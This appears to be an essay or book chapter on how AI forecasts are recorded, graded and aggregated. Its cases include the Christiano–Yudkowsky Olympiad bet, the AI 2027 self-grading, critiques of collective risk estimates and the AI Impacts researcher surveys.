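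Alignment researchers may need the freedom to argue for a method without predicting that it will work, because nobody yet knows which methods will control very capable AI. Someone has to develop each candidate far enough for others to test it, and argue for it in the meantime. Critics who treated every such argument as a forecast would punish useful advocacy.

A proper scoring rule does not have to do this, because it applies to the probability a researcher states, which can be quite different from the conclusion the researcher defends in print. Someone can write the best possible case for a method and separately record an honest 10% chance that it will work. But a funder who sees the 10% may prefer a team that claims 60%. Scoring reduces the second team's advantage only if the funder also looks at how each team's earlier forecasts turned out.

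The larger difficulty is that legislators and journalists usually take a paper as a report of what experts think, though researchers may understand it as a contribution to an argument. *AI 2027* stated openly that it aimed for predictive accuracy, not exhortation. Even so, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note seven months later to prevent misunderstandings, explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI but that their medians were somewhat later. (A long tail of late dates pushes the median past the most likely year.) A reader who took the title to mean that they thought such AI more likely than not by 2027 would have misunderstood their beliefs, even though nobody had misled the reader. Dang and Bright's argument protects researchers who publish ideas for colleagues to test much more than it protects a field whose members ask governments to act on their expectations.

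### The Olympiad bet

Even if beliefs need to be recorded, individuals can record their own. In November 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano, who disagreed about how suddenly AI would advance, looked for a near-term event on which their predictions differed. They chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students, where about 8% of contestants win gold medals.

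*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano 2022) sets out the terms of a bet with Yudkowsky. The question was whether, in any year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before that year's contest would reach the gold-medal standard under time limits. Christiano put the chance at 8%. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, normally problem 6, and a written rule specified when to use problem 3 instead.

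The stake was "epistemic credit", measured in bits. Yudkowsky had put the probability of a gold medal at 16% and Christiano at 8%, so Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit if it happened. If it didn't, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. Someone who had trusted the two men equally would then give Yudkowsky twice Christiano's weight in the first case, and Christiano 1.1 times Yudkowsky's in the second. Christiano thought it would also be reasonable to adjust much less, since neither had considered the question very carefully. But he did say in advance that if he lost, his probability of transformative AI by 2040 might rise from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%.

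In July 2025 a version of Google's Gemini model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold. Olympiad coordinators marked its answers by the same criteria as the students', according to *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025). OpenAI asked three former medallists to mark its own model's answers, and they gave it the same score, according to *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025). Christiano confirmed that he had lost.

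Neither model solved problem 6, so Christiano's 4% forecast fared better. The forecast's wording had already mattered in 2024, when Google DeepMind's systems solved problem 6 after days of computation. Christiano's rule made problem 3 the test that year, because problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, and the systems failed to solve problem 3.

The main bet also needed interpretation. Traders on the prediction market Manifold argued over whether a new model solving the 2024 problems would count. Christiano joined the discussion, recorded in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, and ruled that by then only the 2025 contest counted. This worked because one of the bettors was available to answer and people trusted his ruling.

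The bet succeeded as accountability between two people but provided little evidence about AI. Both men had thought a gold medal unlikely, and their Brier scores, 0.71 for Yudkowsky and 0.85 for Christiano, were much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50%. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the contest happened to be a poor test of progress, because the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve and the sixth was far harder. Christiano had warned that the bet mostly tested an intuition about a field he had never worked in. The two had also looked for an event that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, but found no clear disagreement that would resolve in time.

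Such bets may not change many minds. After the result, one commenter on Christiano's post had lost track of which deeper views had led to the disagreement. One party to a separate bet on the same event, described in *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, asked the other how winning could get people to update their beliefs.

### How the AI 2027 group graded itself

A scenario with many dated predictions offers more to check than a single bet. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Eli Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that quantitative measures of AI progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. They had expected a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and the best model got 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion they had predicted.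 They had imagined that the leading company would be 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals, but found a lead of two months at most.

The 65% depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the predictions. Weighting all 15 equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Because seven of the 15 concerned computing power, they grouped the predictions by category before averaging, which gave 58–66%. They chose the less flattering result and explained why, which counts in their favour. But they had not fixed the method in advance, and a less scrupulous group could have reported 84%.

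In July Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note that raised the estimate to about 75%, and by August the range was 70–90%. Part of the change came from new data, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that the group had also removed some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. This is reasonable for anyone who wants to know the current pace of AI, but it leaves out the failed SWE-bench prediction. The largest remaining error was about how much the public would care about AI. The group wondered whether they had picked the wrong measure, since AI seemed to them more prominent than a year earlier. They may be right, but the experts Tetlock studied defended failed forecasts in much the same way.

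Outside graders have also followed the scenario. After about a year, *AI 2027 tracker* listed 53 predictions: 14 confirmed, 3 ahead of schedule, 10 on track, 4 behind, 13 "emerging" and 9 not yet testable. It has no category for wrong predictions, and it labels only 4 "behind" even though it acknowledges that most of the capability predictions are running late.

### Trackers of public predictions

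Other projects track the predictions of named people, with or without their consent. The AI Prophecy Index covers 56 predictions by Carl Shulman, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ajeya Cotra, three prominent writers on AI, and uses AI to help assess them. In 2024, Aschenbrenner predicted that AI revenue would reach $100 billion a year by mid-2026. The index counts this as confirmed because the cloud businesses of Microsoft, Google and Amazon together took in more than $270 billion, though much of that revenue has nothing to do with AI. In *How did Leopold do?*, another grader called the same prediction Aschenbrenner's "clearest miss" because the best figure was $60 billion, then softened the wording after a commenter objected that this was within a factor of two of the prediction. A third grader, in *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard*, declined to count it as a win.

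The forecast was unusually specific, with an amount and a date. But it had no rule for whose revenue counted or what made it AI revenue, so each grader supplied one after the event. The index also wrongly credits the 2025 Olympiad gold to AlphaProof, an older DeepMind system.

Better tools might reduce such mistakes. Longterm Wiki's *AI System Reliability Tracking* describes a proposal by the research organisation Forethought to have language models collect public figures' statements and check them against later events. The system would score vague claims lower and count deleted statements against the people who made them. It would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars per person, and its results would still depend on whose statements it collected.

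AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records what it calls the "loudest" predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five, and only the prediction of Olympiad gold had come true. The four misses included claims that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and Todd himself with the previous 18 months of progress. He found that most had instead expected slower progress than occurred, and that mainly the company leaders had been too optimistic, though only slightly. Both records can be accurate, since the loudest predictions get attention partly because they are extreme.

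Counting every prediction from one source avoids part of this problem. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded all 69 forecasts it made from 2018 to 2025, and found 33 right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. But the forecasts had no probabilities attached, so the 48% success rate could reflect good judgement about unlikely events or poor judgement about likely ones.

### What individual records cannot show

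Much of this is accountability. Critics can expose a faulty argument without knowing what anyone else believes, and a group that publishes dated predictions can lose credibility when they fail. Two people can also settle a disagreement about one event if they write down the terms and both remain willing to apply them. All of these methods work best for people who have volunteered to be checked, and they are the people who least need supervision.

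The Olympiad bet recorded only two people's probabilities, so it does not show what the rest of the field expected. In 2022 one commenter on the bet guessed that most people working in deep learning would put the chance of a gold medal above Yudkowsky's 16%. Christiano guessed that most academics in AI would be on the other side. The bet could not show which of them was right. Larger groups answered the question in some forecasting tournaments, but those groups were not a sample of the alignment community.

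Even close colleagues can disagree widely. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published three median dates for an AI that could take over all of a leading company's programming: November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Because all three dates are public, readers don't have to guess what the group thinks or treat Kokotajlo as its spokesman. But a policymaker who wants to know what alignment researchers in general expect has only the dates of those who chose to publish.

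## The case that collective forecasts mislead

Some critics think a collective forecast would leave policymakers worse off, because it would look more reliable than the beliefs behind it.

### Markets might harm the science they measure

The philosopher Michael Thicke raised this possibility about betting in *Prediction Markets for Science: Is the Cure Worse than the Disease?* (2017). Hanson and other supporters hope markets will remedy biased peer review and consensus that the evidence does not justify. Thicke doubted that they would, and warned that they could also do harm.

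A prediction market pays people who predict a result but not those who explain it. It favours questions that a judge can settle, which may not be the important ones. It also gives researchers a reason to hide a finding until they have bet on it. Arthur Diamond, commenting on Hanson's original proposal, thought that a shrewd scientist would bet slowly and quietly so that nobody could infer the finding from the trades.

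Hanson answered that a research funder could pay for an automated trader that always offers to buy and sell, at prices that depend only on what it already holds. In a version Hanson designed later, someone who moves the estimate from p to q gains an amount proportional to ln(q/p) if the event happens and ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it does not. With a scale of $100, a researcher who moves the estimate from 50% to 80% gains $47 if the event happens and loses $92 if it does not. If 80% is the right probability, the average profit is about $19. Moving first to 65% and then to 80% earns the same amount, so the researcher can make the whole trade at once and then has little reason to keep the finding secret.

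Hanson also argued that most complaints about markets apply to any prize for research, and that markets should be compared with other ways of funding science. This argument is less convincing against another of Diamond's worries, that scientific progress can make an old hypothesis meaningless. A grant committee can redirect its money when a question stops making sense, but a betting contract has to pay out on its original wording, a problem that has already come up with the term "human-level AI".

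The incentive to hide findings comes from competition, so it applies to markets and to some tournaments with prizes, but not to surveys that only record what researchers believe.

### Probabilities without a basis

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) object to the probability estimates themselves, however researchers collect them. They ask how a forecaster could justify a probability of human extinction from AI to a sceptic.

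Forecasters can estimate a risk by counting similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to human extinction from AI has happened. They can also calculate a risk from a theory. This works for asteroids, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, and physicists can estimate how big an impact would darken the skies enough to destroy agriculture. No comparable theory exists for AI, so forecasters have to rely on their own judgement, and their judgements vary widely. In a 2022 tournament on existential risks, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more. A quarter of the superforecasters, people chosen for their accuracy in earlier tournaments, put it at practically zero.

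Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we cannot use track records to judge whom to trust about very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that each would need to make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule, or about a trillion under the Brier score, for the first to have a 95% chance of getting the better score.

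These figures assume that the two forecasters predict different events. If they answered the same questions, as people in a tournament do, most of the luck would cancel out, because their scores would differ only on the 1% of questions with true probabilities below 1%. Around a hundred thousand questions would then be enough under either rule, or about a thousand if all of them concerned such rare events. The Metaculus record on AI had only 64 questions. Even with the correction, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no existing record can show whether someone who says 1% is more reliable about extinction than someone who says one in a million.

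Critics of collective forecasts also suspect the estimates are too high. People who think AI could change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Policymakers may then misread these estimates. Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described a 15% chance of doom as a techno-optimist's view.

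Narayanan and Kapoor think collective forecasts raise a problem of political legitimacy as well as accuracy. They argue that a government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that the public cannot assess a number without an explanation.

One reader replied beneath the essay that uncertainty is a problem for both sides. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can claim that restricting AI development is likely to increase it. They answer similar complaints by saying that people who want restrictions bear the burden of proof. That is a principle about government, and someone who thinks the burden should fall on those building a possibly dangerous technology will reach the opposite conclusion, even if they agree that nobody can estimate the risk.

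Hickman (2024), then working at Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* by defending probabilities for unique events, partly because they let others see who is repeatedly right about AI progress. But Narayanan and Kapoor accept this last point. They think forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects are worth making, and that success at them is evidence of skill at similar questions.

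Narayanan and 22 co-authors later wrote *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which describes a panel that regularly forecasts AI's effects on areas such as work, science and electricity use. Two of the co-authors, Ezra Karger and Matthew Salganik, had commented on a draft of the 2024 essay. Co-authorship does not commit Narayanan to every question the panel answers, but it is consistent with the essay. He can accept repeated forecasts from named groups about events that observers will be able to check, and still reject a probability of extinction as grounds for restricting AI.

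Even the acceptable questions can mislead. In 2024, more than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus gave a combined 96% chance to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure because the resolution criteria required only that AI match people on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They thought success on these exams was weak evidence that AI could replace workers. A policymaker who read only the question's title would have formed a false belief, even though the forecast was accurate.

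### Copying the group

Once someone publishes a collective forecast, people can start from the group's number and adjust it slightly instead of judging for themselves.

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) tested this on 144 students in Zurich. The students sat in groups of 12, in separate cubicles, and answered factual questions such as how many murders Switzerland had in 2006. Each student answered every question five times and earned money for answers close to the truth. After each round, the students saw the group's average for some questions, everyone's answers for others, and neither for the rest.

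When students could see others' answers, their own answers converged and they grew more confident, but the group's collective answer became hardly any more accurate. Lorenz and colleagues warn that this could mislead a government seeking advice, because if experts cluster tightly around a wrong answer, their agreement makes it look reliable.

In the experiment, the collective answer's error fell slightly with copying. Copying can be harmless to an average because, if everyone moves the same fraction of the way towards it, the average stays where it is and only the spread shrinks. The harm is that an outsider can learn less from the spread.

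The average can also improve if the people who know most revise their answers least. Suppose the true answer is 100 and three people say 110, 200 and 230, for an average of 180. The first is confident and moves a tenth of the way to 180, while the others move halfway. Their new answers are 117, 190 and 205, and the average falls to about 171.

In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) randomly assigned people to one of two kinds of 40-person network, or to a control group that saw nobody else's answers. Participants estimated quantities such as the calories in a meal. The group's estimates became more accurate in networks where everyone had equal influence, but less accurate in networks with one person at the centre.

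Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, re-examined four experiments with 2,885 participants, including these two, and found that the best structure depends on the question. Equal influence worked better when first guesses formed a roughly symmetrical bell curve. Concentrated influence worked better when a few people guessed far too high, because those few could greatly raise an equally weighted average. The Zurich students' first guesses at Switzerland's population density were skewed in this way, with an average of 2,644 people per square kilometre, although the median was 130 and the truth was 184. Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive also have a long tail of late dates, so the encouraging result for equal networks may not apply to them.

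Keeping the group's median forecast secret would not make researchers independent. Kokotajlo, for example, defers to two researchers he respects. Without a published median, researchers may copy whoever is most prominent, which is closer to Becker and colleagues' centralised network.

A better remedy is to collect everyone's first answer before showing them the group's, and to keep both. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the Delphi method as a common way of studying AI's future. In this method, experts answer anonymously, see feedback and answer again. If the record includes the first round, readers can tell how much the experts agreed before the feedback. This works less well when a community forecasts the same question again, because the old median is already public. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the problem is worst when organisers reward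 forecasters for predicting one another's answers, since last year's median is then an obvious guess.

Copying may also affect which research people do. Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, simulated scientists who try whichever of two methods they currently think is better and share the results. In some conditions the community was more likely to settle on the better method when its members knew less about one another's results, although it took longer.

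A simplified example shows how this can happen. An established method works half the time and a new one works 60% of the time, but nobody knows yet that the new one is better. Ten laboratories each try the new method five times. If they pool their 50 results and give up when fewer than half are successes, they have about a 6% chance of all abandoning the better method through bad luck, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. If each laboratory sees only its own results and applies the same rule, about three of the ten will probably give up, but the chance that all ten do is about one in 100,000.

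The benefit is not universal. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, a 2017 reply to Zollman, found that network structure matters less when the research problem is easier, and a real community seldom knows how hard its problem is. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, add that anything that prolongs disagreement can also delay agreement on a correct theory. The scientists in Zollman's model always use the method they think best, whereas real funders can support methods that the median researcher considers unlikely to work. Funders could use a published forecast to identify those methods.

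### A view that nobody holds

Suppose three researchers consider two claims: that companies will build AI more capable than people by 2035, and that nobody will know by then how to control such AI. Ana accepts both. Ben accepts only the first and Chloe only the second. A majority accepts each claim, but only Ana accepts the conclusion that companies will build such AI before anyone can control it. If the group adopts the majority view on each point, it contradicts itself, although every member is consistent.

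The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that changing the voting rule does not solve this. No procedure can handle every consistent combination of individual opinions, count all members equally, apply the same rule to every claim and always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgements. A group has to give up at least one of these requirements. It could vote only on the two claims and deduce the conclusion, or it could vote on the conclusion directly, but in this case the two methods give opposite answers.

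Probabilities have a similar problem. Here three experts estimate the chance of a first event, and of a second event if the first happens:

| | First event | Second event, given the first | Both events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Expert B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Expert C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.143 |

If a report published the median for each step, readers might multiply the medians and conclude that the chance of both events is 0.25. The median of the experts' own answers for both events is 0.09. An advocate could quote either number as the experts' view, though one is nearly three times the other. Arguments about AI catastrophe often have several such steps, so the gap could be larger.

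The organisers can avoid this by asking directly about the combined event and averaging the answers. Averages of the probabilities for complete outcomes are always consistent with each other. In the table they are 0.5 for no first event, 0.357 for the first event alone and 0.143 for both, which add up to 1. They imply that if the first event happens, the chance of the second is 0.143/0.5, or about 0.29, rather than the 0.5 in the table's bottom row. The lower figure is reasonable because it gives more weight to Expert A, who expected the first event and would deserve more credit once it had happened.

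This makes the group's number coherent, but it may still be one that nobody gave. Publishing the individual answers alongside it solves most of the problem and takes little work if the organisers have already collected them.

Organisers can also misdescribe what the group said. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of its LEAP panel to predict how the panel itself would later describe the pace of AI progress. Settling a question this way is called intersubjective resolution. The institute then reported the answers as forecasts of AI progress. A critic, titotal, pointed out the difference in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects only 60% of the panel to call it that, should answer 60%. The institute revised its report but maintained that the main findings were unaffected. Outsiders could find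 the mistake because the institute had published the question's wording.

### Numbers without reasons

A forecasting platform can score a probability automatically, but not the argument behind it. Tournaments also need many questions to tell skill from luck, which leaves little time for each. In one Forecasting Research Institute project on AI risk, participants averaged 55 hours on 38 questions, less than an hour and a half per question. A commenter on *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program*, an announcement of funding for forecasting, judged that earlier grants to platforms had led to disappointing explanations and little visible use by important decision-makers.

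Combining forecasts without knowing the reasons behind them can produce the wrong probability, because the forecasts alone don't show whether people relied on the same evidence. Suppose three analysts each start at 50% and move to 70% after looking at some evidence. The combined probability should be about 93% if their evidence is independent, but 70% if they all read the same report.

*Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* (2026) argues more broadly that forecasting has shown too little benefit to justify its funding. Its author was the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold for about a year, and so had some reason to want forecasting to matter. The author estimates that donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money, have spent close to $100 million on forecasting. People in the movement can point to about 200,000 lives saved by anti-malaria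 charities, but the author found no comparable case of a forecast that led to a demonstrably better decision. The author suggests that people keep forecasting because it is fun and feels productive.

Josh Rosenberg, who runs the Forecasting Research Institute, answered in *Comment on "Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it"* that the institute has informed AI companies' safety policies and advised senior US national security officials, but that most of the details are confidential. As a public example, he said that forecasters in the 2022 tournament expected AI to max out most existing benchmarks within a few years, and that their disagreements about AI's impact turned out not to depend on benchmark progress. These findings helped persuade Open Philanthropy, a large funder, to pay for better benchmarks. Rosenberg conceded that typical experts and superforecasters had often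 underestimated AI progress, and he thought forecasts worked best alongside detailed research that explains them.

The critic replied that it is hard to convince people of something when their jobs depend on not believing it. Eva Vivalt, who is involved in a forecasting platform for social science, knew of no randomised trial of whether forecasts improve decisions, though she was working on one. So the practical value of forecasting remains largely unproven. An organisation offering "accountable beliefs" is also in an awkward position because it cannot show outsiders most of its evidence.

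Holding a community accountable is a more modest aim than improving decisions. A record of forecasts can show that a field was badly wrong even if no official consulted it in time. But a critic who knows only that the median forecast was wrong cannot tell which argument failed. Requiring a short explanation with each forecast would help, though people would submit fewer forecasts.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

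A warning can prevent the disaster it describes. If researchers forecast a 40% chance of catastrophe and governments respond by making AI safer, the absence of a catastrophe will count against the forecast. A forecaster who expects this response might publish a low number, and readers might take it to mean that no response is necessary. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers gave the example of an asteroid that everyone is sure engineers could deflect. The chance of extinction would be close to zero, but only because the engineers would deflect it.

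The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a public forecast can sometimes account for its own effect and still be correct. Suppose the risk is 40% without a published forecast, and publishing a risk of p reduces it to 0.4 − 0.5p. The forecast is correct when p = 0.4 − 0.5p, which gives about 27%. This requires people's reactions to change gradually with the published number. Suppose instead that governments act only on a published risk of 30% or more, and that acting reduces the risk from 40% to 10%. Then no published forecast can be correct. Any forecast of 30% or more is too high, because the risk falls to 10%, and any lower forecast is too low, because the risk stays at 40%.

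Forecasters can deal with this by giving two conditional forecasts of the risk, one if governments adopt a particular policy and one if they do not. For AI, the second condition is hard to define. As the same reader observed, companies already try to make their systems controllable because customers want products that follow instructions, so there is no obvious baseline in which nobody works on safety. The policy therefore has to be specific, such as a legal requirement for outside testing before release.

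## What surveys of AI and safety researchers have recorded

AI researchers have been surveying one another about human-level machines for more than fifty years, so part of the missing record may already exist. The newest figures come from the safety community. In February 2026, 59 people invited to the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting about risks to humanity's survival, agreed to share their estimates. The median year by which they gave a 50% chance of AI that could automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy was 2033. Their median probability that humanity would die out or permanently lose power before 2100, from any cause, was 25%.

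The latest large survey of AI researchers in general is older, from October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports answers from 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues. Together they gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When they were asked about every job instead of every task, the date was 2116.

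AI Impacts, the Berkeley research group behind that survey, ran another in 2024. In October 2025 its *FAQ* still described the results as coming soon, and in early 2026 *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still used the 2023 survey as the most recent large one. Policymakers who wanted to know what AI researchers expected were therefore relying on answers given less than a year after ChatGPT's release.

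### From 67 computer scientists to 2,778 authors

In 1973 the computer scientist Donald Michie published a poll of 67 British and American colleagues. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that about half of those who answered a question on the risk of machines taking over human affairs called it negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial. At a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 41% of voters said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would take more than 50 years.

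Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, both philosophers, ran a survey in 2012 and 2013. They wrote to attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. The response rate was 31% overall, but ranged from 10% for the Greek association to 65% for the AGI conferences, whose attendees supplied 72 of the 170 replies. The median date was 2040 for both the AGI group and all respondents combined, and 2050 for the most cited authors.

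AI Impacts reduced this problem by writing to everyone it could reach who had published at particular venues in the previous year.

| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Even chance, tasks or professions | Even chance, all jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 31% | 2040 | not asked |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
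| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The first row is not comparable with the others. Müller and Bostrom asked about AI that could carry out most human professions as well as a typical person, while AI Impacts asked about every task. *Forecasting AI Progress*, which reports a 2019 survey, used "almost all economically relevant tasks". *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Severin Field, 2025) defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. If the median differs between two of these surveys, opinions may have changed, or the surveys may just have asked different questions.

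The low response rates matter less than they might seem to, because the invitation to the 2023 survey described its topic as the future of AI progress, without mentioning risk, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. AI Impacts also found that respondents who had thought little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 5% to human extinction or a similar disaster, the same as the whole sample.

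That check also shows that only about 10% of respondents said the subject particularly interested them, so the survey records the expectations of people who build AI systems rather than those of the alignment community.

### One event, 69 years apart

AI Impacts asked about human-level AI in two ways, assigning respondents to each at random. Some estimated when unaided machines would be able to do "every task" better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. The answers were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, although machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, or nearly, because jobs consist of tasks. The two dates were also more than 60 years apart in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

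Grace and colleagues do not know why people gave later dates when asked about jobs than when asked about tasks. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about jobs came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after a request to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. People who have just thought about such a job may well give a later date.

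The second effect came from whether the survey asked for a year or a probability. Half the respondents named the year by which an event would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening. The other half gave the probability that it would happen within a fixed number of years. For all tasks, the combined answers put a 50% chance 17 years away when respondents named years, and 34 years away when they gave probabilities.

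Together, the two effects make selective quotation easy. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the raw medians. A writer who thinks advanced AI is close can report that the median researcher expects an even chance of it within 20 years, while one who thinks it is remote can report from the same survey that the median researcher gives the full automation of work a 10% chance within 50 years.

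Even after the event, people could still quote whichever of the jobs and tasks forecasts scored better, because nobody has said which one represents the field. AI Impacts' combined answers give a 20% chance that machines will meet the all-jobs definition by 2051 and a more than 50% chance that they will meet the all-tasks definition by then. If machines meet both by 2051, the Brier score (lower is better) will be 0.64 for the jobs forecast and below 0.25 for the tasks forecast. If they meet neither, it will be 0.04 for jobs and above 0.25 for tasks.

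Readers know about these effects only because AI Impacts randomly assigned the wordings and published the results for each. A survey with one wording would have produced one date, with no sign that the wording affected it.

### How AI Impacts re-analysed the answers

Adamczewski re-analysed the 2023 data for AI Impacts. Each respondent had supplied three points, such as the years by which they thought an event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. AI Impacts had fitted a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each respondent's points and then averaged the curves. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three points. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the chance on the fitted curve was 99.98%.

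Adamczewski used more flexible curves that match every answer, which made little difference to the group's result. The result changed more when he pooled the answers about tasks with those about jobs and took the median probability for each year instead of the average. His analysis gave a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. In the original analysis, the curve for jobs did not reach 80% until 2843.

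A single curve makes it harder for people to pick whichever date suits them, and Adamczewski found that the press and others had reported the date for tasks far more widely than the date for jobs. But 2073 is a compromise between answers to two questions, and it depends on a method chosen after the answers had been collected. Adamczewski had very little confidence that the median was better than the average here. AI Impacts plans to use his code for later surveys, which would at least fix the method before anyone sees the answers.

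Showing the disagreement may be his more useful change, because policymakers can't see it from a median. For 2048, a quarter of respondents gave a chance below 1% and another quarter gave more than 60%. On jobs, the estimates for 2080 and 2100 fell into two clusters, one near zero and one near certainty.

### Which milestones have come true

The surveys also asked when 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, transcribing speech and winning the World Series of Poker, would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do the task within a year if it chose to. Many of the forecast dates have now passed, so these forecasts are the part of the record that people can check. It is easy to recognise that a task is feasible once a laboratory has done it, but hard to prove that a task is not yet feasible, since laboratories may not have tried it.

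Levermore (2023), of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, graded the 2016 survey's forecasts after six and a half years. He judged that AI had reached 10 of the 32 milestones; the experts' median forecasts had implied about 9. Their Brier score, on which lower is better, was 0.21. It would have been about 0.27 if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every milestone to take two-thirds as long.

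The experts' good score came mostly from getting the total number of milestones about right. They did less well at predicting which milestones would come first. Someone who knew only that about 9 of the 32 would happen, and gave each milestone a 28% chance, would have scored 0.22. This comparison is a little unfair to the experts because Levermore rounded most of their probabilities down to 10% or 50%.

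In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the writer Scott Alexander graded the same survey with the help of three judges and at first found it astonishingly accurate. Six milestones had arrived earlier than the median forecasts from 2016, and six had arrived late or were overdue. The median forecast for an AI that could write a good high-school history essay was 2023, the same year Alexander lists for its arrival.

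The 2022 survey repeated the questions word for word, and this time the experts did badly. Nine milestones came earlier than the median forecasts and none came later. Some had been reached before the survey began. An AI had beaten top poker players in 2019, for example, but the median respondent in 2022 expected this in 2027. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed and reached five more milestones, for which the median forecasts had been 4 to 10 years.

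Alexander suspects that many experts were expressing how hard a task sounded rather than forecasting a date. Someone who thinks a task is "hard but not impossible" may say six years whenever anyone asks. For a task that AI could first do in 2022, that answer would have been about right in 2016 but badly wrong in 2022. The median milestone date was three years later in the second survey, which came six years after the first. This shift is halfway between what we would see if experts kept to the same date and if they always gave the same number of years.

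If Alexander is right, the success of the 2016 survey was partly luck, and someone who had seen only that survey would have trusted the field too much.

The largest errors were in mathematics. In 2016, the median forecast for when AI would prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal was 2066, and by 2022 it was 2037. AI systems were proving such theorems by 2026, about 40 years earlier than the 2016 forecast and about ten years earlier than the 2022 forecast. In the 2023 survey, researchers still expected AI to reach this milestone about 20 years after it would write a bestselling novel.

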